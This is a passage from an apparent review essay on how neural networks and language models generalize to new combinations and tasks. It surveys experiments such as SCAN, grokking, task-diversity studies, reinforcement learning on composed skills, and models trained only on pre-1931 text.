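| A random 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other commands in full | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
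| Everything that takes up to 22 actions | Everything that takes 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other commands in full | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks could recombine words that had appeared in many training commands. After training on a random 4% of the commands, about 840 of them, they translated roughly 93% of the rest correctly. But a network that had been trained on "jump" about 10,000 times, always alone, and had also learned "run twice", could not translate "jump twice".

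The network did better on "turn left" because that command's action also appears in the translations of other commands. For example, "walk left" translates to LTURN WALK, so training showed how LTURN combines with other actions, whereas JUMP occurred in no other translation. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the network's internal representation of "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to that of "look", while the closest match to "jump" scored only 0.15. Nothing in training showed that "jump" behaves like the other verbs, so the network did not apply what it had learned about them to "jump".

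This failure is a reasoning gap by the usual definition, since the network translated both "jump" and "run twice" correctly. Training on more varied examples largely closed the gap. With 8 different longer "jump" commands in training, the network's score on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

The length failure was harder to fix. When Lake and Baroni gave the best network the number of actions to write, its accuracy was still only 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

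SCAN has limits as a test. The networks started with no knowledge of English, and Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They also did not test people on SCAN. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization.

### Training a network to combine

Lake and Baroni had suggested that a network might learn to combine known parts if it practised in many small environments with similar rules. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they tried this with a transformer, the design behind current language models. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, used 100,000 training episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. In each language, four words stood for colours and three for operations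 on colours. The network received example phrases with their translations and had to translate new phrases in the same language. Because the words' meanings changed between episodes, the network had to infer them from the examples.

The network's weights stayed fixed at test time, so it was using in-context learning. In one version of the test language, "dax" meant red and "fep" meant "repeat the previous colour three times", so "dax fep" was red, red, red. Twenty-five people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The network's most systematic run scored 82.4% when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers from its probabilities, and 100% when it gave its most likely answer. The 80.7% and 82.4% scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed typical human errors into the training answers at about the human rate.

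They also applied the method to SCAN, swapping the meanings of words during training. The error rate on the "jump" test fell from 99.27% to 0.22%, but the network got every answer wrong on the length test.

An obvious objection is that the training supplied the skill being tested. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argued that the method works, if at all, only in a very narrow setup. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested how narrow. The operations in the training languages always produced between two and eight colours. The network could learn a word for "repeat" with any number in that range, though less reliably for larger numbers, but it could not learn "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When they retrained the network without operations of length four, it could not reliably learn those either,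 although its training included both shorter and longer ones.

The original network also failed on some phrases within the range. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new phrases in the language from Lake and Baroni's main test. The network translated 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none. They did not test people on these phrases, but they strongly suspect that people would do better.

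Lake and Baroni had already conceded that the method does not carry over to episodes unlike those in training. The objection is therefore right about how far the network generalizes, but it doesn't make the result trivial. The test language was new to the network, and earlier networks had failed at this use of a newly learned word. Goodale and Mascarenhas remark that the method resembles pretraining more than ordinary meta-learning. On that view, practice on many languages made new words easy for the network, but new kinds of rule were still hard. Much broader pretraining had not produced the same skill by 2023, when GPT-4 scored 58% on the task.

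### Why comparison transferred and composition did not

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small transformer, trained from scratch, could combine two facts without writing down an intermediate step. They also looked inside the network to see why combination fails. A network that has learned that Ada's husband is Max and that Max was born in 1964 should be able to complete "Ada's husband was born in" with "1964".

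The training set contained 40,000 randomly generated facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. It also included two-step conclusions, about seven per fact, drawn only from 95% of the facts. The remaining 5% appeared only as single statements. One test required new conclusions from the 95%, and a harder one required conclusions from the 5%.

The network had fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it had never scored above 9.2% on the easier test. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and the score rose to almost 100%. This late jump from memorizing to generalizing is known as grokking. The score on the harder test was still zero after two million steps.

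The result was different when the task was to compare two entities, for example by age. Some facts again appeared in the training data only as single statements, but after long training the network could compare entities using them.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues ran the network on a question and on a slightly altered version, then copied one internal state from the altered run into the original run to see whether it changed the answer. In the composition task, the lower layers looked up the first fact and passed the person in the middle, Max in the example, to the upper layers, which looked up Max's year of birth. Information in a transformer moves upward through the layers, so the upper layers could not retrieve facts stored in the lower ones and needed their own copies. Training encouraged storing a fact in the upper layers only if it had served as the second step of some conclusion,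 and the facts in the 5% never had.

The network didn't need such a copy to compare two ages, because it looked up both in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the higher ones. It could therefore use a fact that had only appeared on its own in training.

The same analysis suggests why generalization came late. To memorize everything, the network has to store the 40,000 facts and about 274,000 conclusions. Looking facts up in two steps requires at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The network memorizes first, but training penalizes large weights and so slowly favours the two-step method, which stores less. Generalization came sooner with more conclusions per fact, but not with more facts and the same number of conclusions each. Adding facts in this way also left the score on the harder test at zero.

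The 5% test isolates a failure of reasoning unusually well, because the network knew both facts and had mastered the rule on other facts. But it covers only reasoning without written steps. A model that writes down "Max" can start again from the lower layers, where the fact about his birth is stored. Wang and colleagues also improved transfer by making layers share weights, which suggests that the obstacle lies partly in the transformer's design.

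### More data or more combinations?

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether scale can produce composition. The more optimistic one, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), built tasks from 16 modules, each a table of weights. Each task combined up to three of these tables in varying strengths, and their sum set the weights of a small network. A second network, the learner, received a description of the task and an input, and had to predict the small network's output. There are 560 ways to choose three of the 16 modules, and varying their strengths further increases the number of possible tasks.

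Redhardt and colleagues trained a plain network with no special machinery for combining parts. As they increased the number of training tasks, the network became accurate on held-out tasks. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Larger networks did better if they had enough tasks to learn from. The networks did well whether the task description listed the modules, used words or gave examples. The fit on held-out tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

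Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate all these tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorizing the tasks would take exponentially more. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

The training tasks had to include every module, and no group of modules could appear only with one another. Rare modules also lowered the score, but a few very popular ones did not. The paper was first titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the later wording, "can lead", fits these findings better.

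In the more pessimistic study, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained networks to recognize two properties of a picture, such as colour and shape. In their (n, k) design, each property has n possible values, which gives n² combinations, and each value appears in k of them during training. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, the network trains on 8 of the 16 combinations and is tested on the other 8. Other details, such as position, vary freely, so the researchers can add pictures without adding combinations.

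With three values per property and k = 2, the networks were nearly perfect on combinations from training, but accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits fell by about 78% when the digits appeared in new colours. To test the effect of quantity alone, Uselis and colleagues set k to 1 and used four times as many pictures, but accuracy on new combinations was still 60–80% lower. More variety helped. Networks that saw under 10% of the combinations performed at chance on new ones, those that saw 25–75% reached 60–80% accuracy, and those that saw more than 75% exceeded 90% on most of the picture sets. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test scores to choose which version of each network to report.

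The studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest, because Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations to the training data, while Uselis and colleagues added more pictures of combinations already in it. In the k = 1 test, no number of extra pictures could have helped. If every red object in training is a square and every square is red, a network can label anything red a "square" without making a mistake in training. More red squares would not correct this, just as more even numbers would not have taught Marcus's network to copy a final 1. This training set also breaks the rule that no group of modules may appear only with one another.

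The studies differ on how much variety is enough. In the picture study, reliable results required most of the combinations, while Redhardt's learner needed a shrinking share as the number of tasks grew. One likely reason is the size of the vocabulary. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that always trained on one third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, it succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not learned, but with four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it succeeded on only 29%. When the vocabulary is larger, the same share of commands includes each word in more combinations. Another possible reason is that Redhardt's learner received a complete description of each task, whereas a vision network has to work out the properties from the pixels.

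Both studies also looked inside the networks that succeeded. Redhardt and colleagues could recover a task's modules from simple weighted sums of the learner's internal activity. Uselis and colleagues found a more specific pattern in their vision networks: the representation of a combination was close to the sum of its parts. If red square is "red + square", then

red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square,

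and a network can represent a red circle without having seen one. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the sums are exact and the parts sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalization.

They then examined large pretrained vision models, including CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures. These models had part of this additive structure and did better on new combinations than a network trained from scratch. But they were not perfect, and they kept improving as the final classifier trained on more combinations. Their pretraining may also have had gaps. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, most pairings of common adjectives and nouns, such as "melted apple", were rare or absent.

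### Random combinations of skills

For large language models, researchers can choose combinations at random and estimate how many the training data could have contained. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Skill-Mix* to test Arora and Goyal's counting argument. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The model must write a text of at most k − 1 sentences on a randomly chosen topic, showing k randomly chosen skills. This is hard for people too, and the researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for a text with four skills.

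GPT-4, the strongest model tested, earned full marks for 94% of the combinations with two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six. The open model LLaMA-2-70B scored 28% with two skills and 2% with three. The scores count the best of three attempts. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its grades.

In a stricter version of the test, Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the model's text named it. GPT-4 then succeeded on 12% of the combinations with five skills and 8% of those with six. Based on how often the skills and topics appear in a public text collection, they estimated that training data of up to 50 billion sentences would contain at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones. Even if GPT-4 had solved every combination it had seen in training, about two fifths of its successes with five skills,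 and nearly all of those with six, would have been on combinations it had not seen.

The estimate assumes that skills occur independently of each other, which Yu and colleagues could check only for pairs. It also uses the public collection in place of GPT-4's secret training data. If the real data were ten times as large, it could contain up to 70% of the five-skill combinations, and those results would no longer be evidence of new combinations. The six-skill results still would be, because the data could contain at most about 1% of those combinations. These scores are best read as early evidence that a pretrained model can combine skills in new ways. They don't indicate how well current models do it, since much stronger models have appeared since 2023.

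### Reinforcement learning on combinations

After pretraining, developers now often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Practising skills separately does not seem to be enough for models to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, models that had practised single skills often scored above 69% on them, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required two skills together.

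Yuan, Chen and colleagues got a more encouraging result in their 2026 conference paper *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine single skills it already has, as in f(g(x)), which applies one function to the result of another.

A later study, *Select and Improve* (2026), found that this depends on what the model has seen beforehand. The researchers trained a model on worked algebra examples, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If the worked examples included two-problem chains, the model improved substantially on the longer ones. Without them it did not improve at all, although it could solve the problems individually. The paper describes this as "in tension with" the result of Yuan and colleagues. A possible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens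 attempts that succeed, so it cannot help a model that never completes a chain.

A small amount of practice at combining skills can help a lot. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a method that joins existing problems in pairs, so that a model needs the first answer to solve the second. On chains of three problems, the smallest of four models scored 69.4% after training on these pairs, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. The largest scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that practice on individual skills may not be enough for combining them.

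How well models combine steps also depends on how the steps fit together. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could use more numbers than in training and find solutions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak on expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

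In all of these studies, "new" means absent from the training that followed pretraining. Pretraining may have included similar combinations, so the studies cannot show that reinforcement learning created the ability from nothing.

### What breadth has to contain

A model's ability to combine known parts depends less on the number of examples than on what each part appears with. Thirty-two varied commands containing "jump" helped the model use the word in new combinations more than thousands of repetitions of the word alone. The parts also have to appear in the roles they will later play, which the facts in Wang's 5% did not, and their combinations have to overlap enough to show which part has which effect. Some of the training has to require combining parts, or later practice may have no such ability to strengthen.

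Ordinary text partly meets these conditions without anyone planning it. A larger collection of web text adds both new combinations and repetitions, which Uselis and colleagues deliberately separated. More text can therefore improve composition in practice, even if the quantity itself is not the cause.

Web text combines common words with thousands of others, but it may combine a rare word with only a handful. A pretrained model should therefore be good at new combinations of common parts and weaker with parts that nearly always appeared in the same setting during training. For example, it might perfectly recite the definition of an obscure legal term that appeared hundreds of times in its training data, but still misapply the term in a contract.

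## Experiments that vary the range of training tasks

If broad training gives a model reusable skills, a model trained on enough different tasks should also solve tasks it was not trained on. Researchers can test this by training otherwise identical networks on narrower or wider ranges of tasks.

### From a list of tasks to a general method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this test with linear rules in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of them plus random noise. The eight coefficients defined the task. A transformer received up to 16 examples of one task in its prompt and had to predict the next output, which required learning the task in context. The researchers generated a set of tasks with random coefficients before training and trained the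 transformer only on those. They varied the number of tasks but kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million.

The transformer could do well in training either by comparing the examples with the tasks on the list or by estimating the coefficients from the examples alone. The best version of each method has a known formula, so the researchers could check which method the transformer's predictions resembled.

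The best list method gives each task on the list a weight proportional to

exp(−E / 2σ²),

where E is the sum of the task's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. It then predicts with the weighted average of the listed tasks. The best general method, ridge regression, chooses the coefficients that minimize

sum of squared errors + σ² × sum of squared coefficients.

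The last term pulls the estimates slightly toward zero, because the researchers had drawn the true coefficients from a bell curve centred there.

Suppose a rule has only one coefficient, the list contains only the coefficients 1 and 2, and the prompt shows that 1 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 6. The squared errors add up to 20 for coefficient 1 and 5 for coefficient 2. The list method therefore gives almost all the weight to 2, although 2 fits badly. Ridge regression gives 15/5.25, or about 2.86, which is close to 3, the coefficient that fits both examples exactly.

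Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the list method. They were nearly optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, their predictions moved toward ridge regression, and beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks they solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does. When Raventós and colleagues added more examples of the same tasks, transformers just below the threshold moved away from ridge regression, while those above it moved closer.

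It is unclear why transformers learn the general method, since the list method would still have produced smaller errors in training. Limited memory may be part of the reason. A smaller transformer reached its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, as one would expect if it could store fewer tasks. But the larger transformer did better on new tasks than a list method that used blurred versions of the training tasks, so imprecise memory cannot be the whole explanation.

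The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, reaching about 65,000 tasks for 32 coefficients. The number of tasks needed to cover the whole space of rules grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the transformers evidently did not need a practised task close to every possible rule. The reliability premise fails here if "near the training data" means near a practised task, but it can still hold if "near" means from the same family, because every test task was a linear rule with coefficients drawn in the same way as in training.

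Variety in training can also determine which of several rules a network learns, which was Marcus's concern about his copying network. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) studies training sequences in which two rules always give the correct answer, copying from a particular position and a more general copying rule. It proves that a simple transformer avoids the positional shortcut if the training sequences are varied enough. But breadth can have a drawback. The review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a proof by Azizian and Hasan that the choice of pretraining tasks involves a trade-off between coping with changed conditions and learning from few examples.

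### Functions outside the training families

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function families. In one mixture, half the functions were linear with 20 active coefficients, and the other half were linear with only two. The model trained on this mixture did about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone, so it could identify the family from 16 examples with almost no loss of accuracy.

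Another model was trained on straight lines and waves, and it could continue either one correctly from examples. Yadlowsky and colleagues then gave it examples from a line and a wave added together. Its predictions were reasonable when one of the two dominated the sum, but erratic when both contributed substantially. No training example had added two functions, so the result is consistent with the experiments in which networks needed some practice at combining parts.

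The model also failed on extreme versions of a family it had seen in training. The waves in training had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 in a billion had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Predictions were good for moderately rare frequencies but poor for extremely rare ones.

Both results may reflect the same principle. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear rules in a simplified, one-layer transformer. The theory implies that the model generalizes throughout the *span* of its training tasks, which is every rule that can be built by scaling and adding them, but not beyond it. Suppose some training tasks depend only on inputs 1 and 2, and the others only on inputs 1 and 3. The model should also handle a rule that depends on inputs 2 and 3, although no training task did. It should make errors on a rule that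 depends on input 4, and the errors should grow with the importance of that input.

Kwon and colleagues prove their result for linear rules, and the sum of two linear rules is another linear rule. Their proof does not cover a line plus a wave, although that sum might seem to be in the span of lines and waves. It belongs to neither of the families that Yadlowsky's model was trained on.

### Letter puzzles and chain of thought

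These transformers gave their answers directly, but language models often do better when they first write out a chain of thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether written steps help a model go beyond its training data. They used two operations on strings of letters. "Replace" changes each letter to the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" takes the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Models trained from scratch had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate string.

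The researchers changed the task, the length or the format of the puzzles. In one test that changed the task, the training data contained every pair of operations except move followed by move. Models scored 100% on familiar pairs but 0.01% on the missing one. They always wrote the correct string after the first move but almost always got the final string wrong. In the training data, the operation after a move was always replace, so a model could learn "after a move, replace" without making any training errors, just as Marcus's network could learn to end every number in 0.

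Another model was trained only on the replace operation followed by the move operation. When prompted to apply them in reverse order, it gave the right final string but the wrong intermediate one. Because the two operations give the same result in either order, the model could reach the right answer by following the order from its training, so a correct answer did not prove that the written steps were correct.

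In the length test, models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to reach four. Models trained on only one number of operations also failed on other numbers of operations. In the format test, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. Insertions hurt performance most, and changes to the string or the names of the operations hurt it more than changes elsewhere.

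Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain of thought is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also proved an upper bound on a model's test error that includes the term 2BΔ, where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures the difference between training and test data on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two do not overlap at all, as in the missing-pair test, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which makes it as uninformative as the spam-filter bound.

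Models that had failed on a new pair of operations quickly learned the pair once examples of it made up about 0.015% of additional training data.

### What small models can establish about large ones

The models in the missing-pair test had practised only three pairs of operations, so their failure is weak evidence about a model trained on much of the written record. In Raventós's experiment, someone who had stopped at 64 training tasks would have wrongly concluded that transformers cannot learn new linear rules from examples, because transformers trained on longer lists of tasks did learn them.

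Zhao and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They found similar failures in models with up to 3 billion weights, so size alone did not make up for narrow data. They also fine-tuned (trained further) two broadly pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, and saw similar trends. Before fine-tuning, both models had given random answers to the puzzles. The test therefore shows that broad pretraining does not ensure that a model will generalize from narrow practice. It did not measure how well a broadly pretrained model follows a new rule explained in plain words, which is closer to how people use these models.

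Small experiments are good for identifying causes because the researcher can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. They can also refute general claims. Raventós and colleagues refuted the claim that a transformer can only retrieve tasks it was trained on, and the results on the letter puzzles refute any claim that written steps are enough for generalization.

Thresholds are much harder to apply to large models. As Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them, so we can't tell whether a language model has passed its equivalent of 32,768 tasks. Making the experiments even slightly more like a language model's task can also be difficult. When Yadlowsky and colleagues tried this by replacing the numbers in their experiment with symbols, the model hardly learned anything.

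A more realistic experiment starts with a pretrained language model and varies its later training. In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on many language tasks. For each task, the model had to state a general rule from a few examples before it saw the question. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 53% to 63%. A standard method that trained the model across many tasks without asking for rules lowered accuracy to 29%. This suggests that what a model has to do with varied tasks can matter as much as their variety. The held-out tasks came from BIG-Bench, a public collection, so pretraining may have included them.

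### How much exposure reinforcement learning needs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled pretraining in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of computer-generated arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in a story about animals in a zoo or about schools in a city. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

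One experiment varied the length of the calculation. After pretraining on problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems of familiar length, but did not increase the share that it could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally, did increase that share, even for problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped little, because the model almost never solved them.

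In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining problems that were set in a school. These problems all had two operations, while those set in a zoo had up to 20. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths. With a share of 0% or 0.1%, the model did not learn to solve longer school problems. With 1%, it could solve even those with 20 operations.

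One percent is a large share here, since it amounts to 100 million tokens in this experiment and most specialized subjects make up far less than 1% of web text. The share needed also depends on what the examples contain. In another version, pretraining included school problems of all lengths, and a 0.1% share was enough for substantial transfer, even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

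The model failed at 0% at least partly because its training data lacked information it needed. The problems leave some relations unstated, for example that a city's total number of schools is the sum of its elementary schools, high schools and medical schools. A model trained on no school problems has had no chance to learn this. At 0.1%, the model had seen such problems, but apparently too few to help.

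Zhang and colleagues also tested *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to predict text, but from a narrower collection close to the target problems. With the same total computing budget, mid-training and reinforcement learning together beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separated missing skills from missing combinations of skills more sharply, using three small language models that already had ordinary pretraining. The tasks used two operations on a five-digit string. One rotated the string by one place, and the other added 3 to its first digit, wrapping around so that 9 became 2. Test problems required two to four operations and always included both types. Qu gave the models different amounts of preparation and then the same reinforcement learning. The table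 shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after the reinforcement learning.

| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

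After separate practice, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but never solved a combined test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning closed part of this reasoning gap in only one model, Gemma. According to the training logs, Gemma had already solved 6 of 2,000 combined training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. These results support the explanation suggested earlier for the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning teaches composition, namely that it helps only if the model sometimes completes a combination by itself.

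Skills and combinations cannot always be separated, however. Some models learned only rotation on its own and saw the other operation only in 300 combined examples. When Qu asked for that operation alone, these models almost always failed, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions. A test of isolated skills can therefore suggest a gap in training coverage when the model has the skill but cannot use it in the form the test requires.

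### Three kinds of new mathematics problem

Real mathematics does not divide into parts as neatly as tasks with rotated strings do. The *OMEGA* benchmark, whose results on combining skills were described earlier, also tests two other kinds of generalization. It uses 40 problem generators from fields such as algebra, geometry and logic, and matches each kind of test problem with easier or more conventional training problems.

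| Kind | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on a harder case | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional: two methods together | Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative: a different method | Count the five-letter words that one can form from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the words of length n that one can form from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c |

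The word problems illustrate a change of method. One can solve the training problem by going through the cases with three, two or one c. That becomes unmanageable for a general n, but one can instead count all the words and subtract the impossible ones. Three letters form 3^n words of length n, and only the three words that repeat a single letter throughout need too many copies of a letter, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

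The researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with 1,000 training problems for each setting. Exploratory generalization improved most, although unevenly. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Accuracy on compositional problems mostly rose by 6 points or less, and on transformative problems it often stayed at 0%. Accuracy rose by 10 points on one set of transformative problems, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on the simplest of them.

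*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) later tested a 7B model on 100 transformative problems. The model already solved 42 of them before the additional training, and no version of it solved another 34, so only about 24 could show any difference between training methods. A low or unchanged average may therefore reflect the choice of problems as well as a general inability to change methods.

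*OMEGA* also tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Their accuracy fell from near 100% on the easiest problems to near zero on the hardest, much as Apple researchers found with puzzles. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle in at least one type of problem, finding the rank of a matrix (the number of its independent rows). In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, the share of written reasoning devoted to calculation fell from about 65% at the easiest level to below 40% at the hardest, and guesses replaced it. The remaining calculations were more accurate than those at easier levels. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores do not show what current models can do.

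Further training can even make a model less flexible. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 70% of the transformative matrix problems. After reinforcement learning on the conventional method, its score rose 56 points on conventional matrix problems and fell 30 points on transformative ones.

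## Models trained without a whole subject

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about what a model's pretraining data contains by leaving out a whole subject and testing what the model can still do. The simplest way is to train only on old text. For example, nothing written before 1931 contains Python code.

### A model from 1930 writes Python

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. Both models are small by current standards, so talkie's failures could reflect its size. Comparing it with the twin helps isolate the effect of the missing text.

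Levine and his co-authors gave a Python programming test to several such pairs of old and modern models. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, so the old models had to learn the language in context, much as Raventós's transformers learned linear rules. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

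The modern models did far better, as one would expect, since web text includes code. The old models solved some problems and improved slowly but steadily with scale. But each of their correct programs was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. If a is 0 and z is 25, the function computes

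code letter = (letter + 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means that counting starts again at a after z. The word "hello" becomes "mjqqt". The model had to write the function that decodes such messages. It copied the line and replaced the plus sign with a minus sign:

letter = (code letter − 5) mod 26.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that copies lines with slight changes will sometimes be correct given 100 attempts. Also, people wrote about ciphers and subtraction long before 1930, so the idea of undoing a step was not new to the model, even though the notation was. The result refutes only an extreme form of the reliability premise, under which a model never trained on code could not write any correct program.

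Further training on a new subject made more difference to talkie than a few examples in a prompt did. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm reports training talkie further on 100,000 records of software agents working through programming problems. The resulting model attempted 446 repair tasks from real software projects and solved 4.48% of them on average. The modern twin solved 5.75% after the same training, according to ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*. Talkie solved between 16 and 23 tasks in each of five runs, while the twin solved 23, 23 and 31 in three runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

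On this test, text from before 1931 prepared a model to learn programming nearly as well as text from the web did. But both models scored so low that the test could easily have missed a real difference between them.

### Leaks from the future

Experiments like these depend on keeping out later text, which is difficult. A library may record the wrong date for a modern document, or an old book may come with a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and his co-authors filtered their collection with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The researchers call such models free of contamination "by construction",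 but that is true only if the filter works. Facts about modern history would not help a model write Python, but if text containing them slipped through, some code may have too.

Talkie's weaknesses do not all come from missing subjects. On standard tests, it was similar to its twin at understanding language and handling numbers, but it knew less. When Levine and his co-authors removed questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930, the knowledge gap shrank by roughly half. They suspect the rest comes from a different mix of subjects and from errors in the machine transcription of old pages. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

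Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's library. Training such a model to chat can also introduce modern ideas. Levine's team had used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and converse with it during this stage. In TypewriterLM's chat training, an answer could contain only words from an old source passage and a short list of function words such as "the".

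Luo and her co-authors then asked the models about historical events. A chat version of TypewriterLM correctly described 0.6% of the 1,168 events after its cutoff, and for 0.1% it also gave the right year. They traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications. The library's records dated these by the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

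The low figures may partly reflect poor recall in general. The same chat model gave correct accounts and years for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for talkie, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too.

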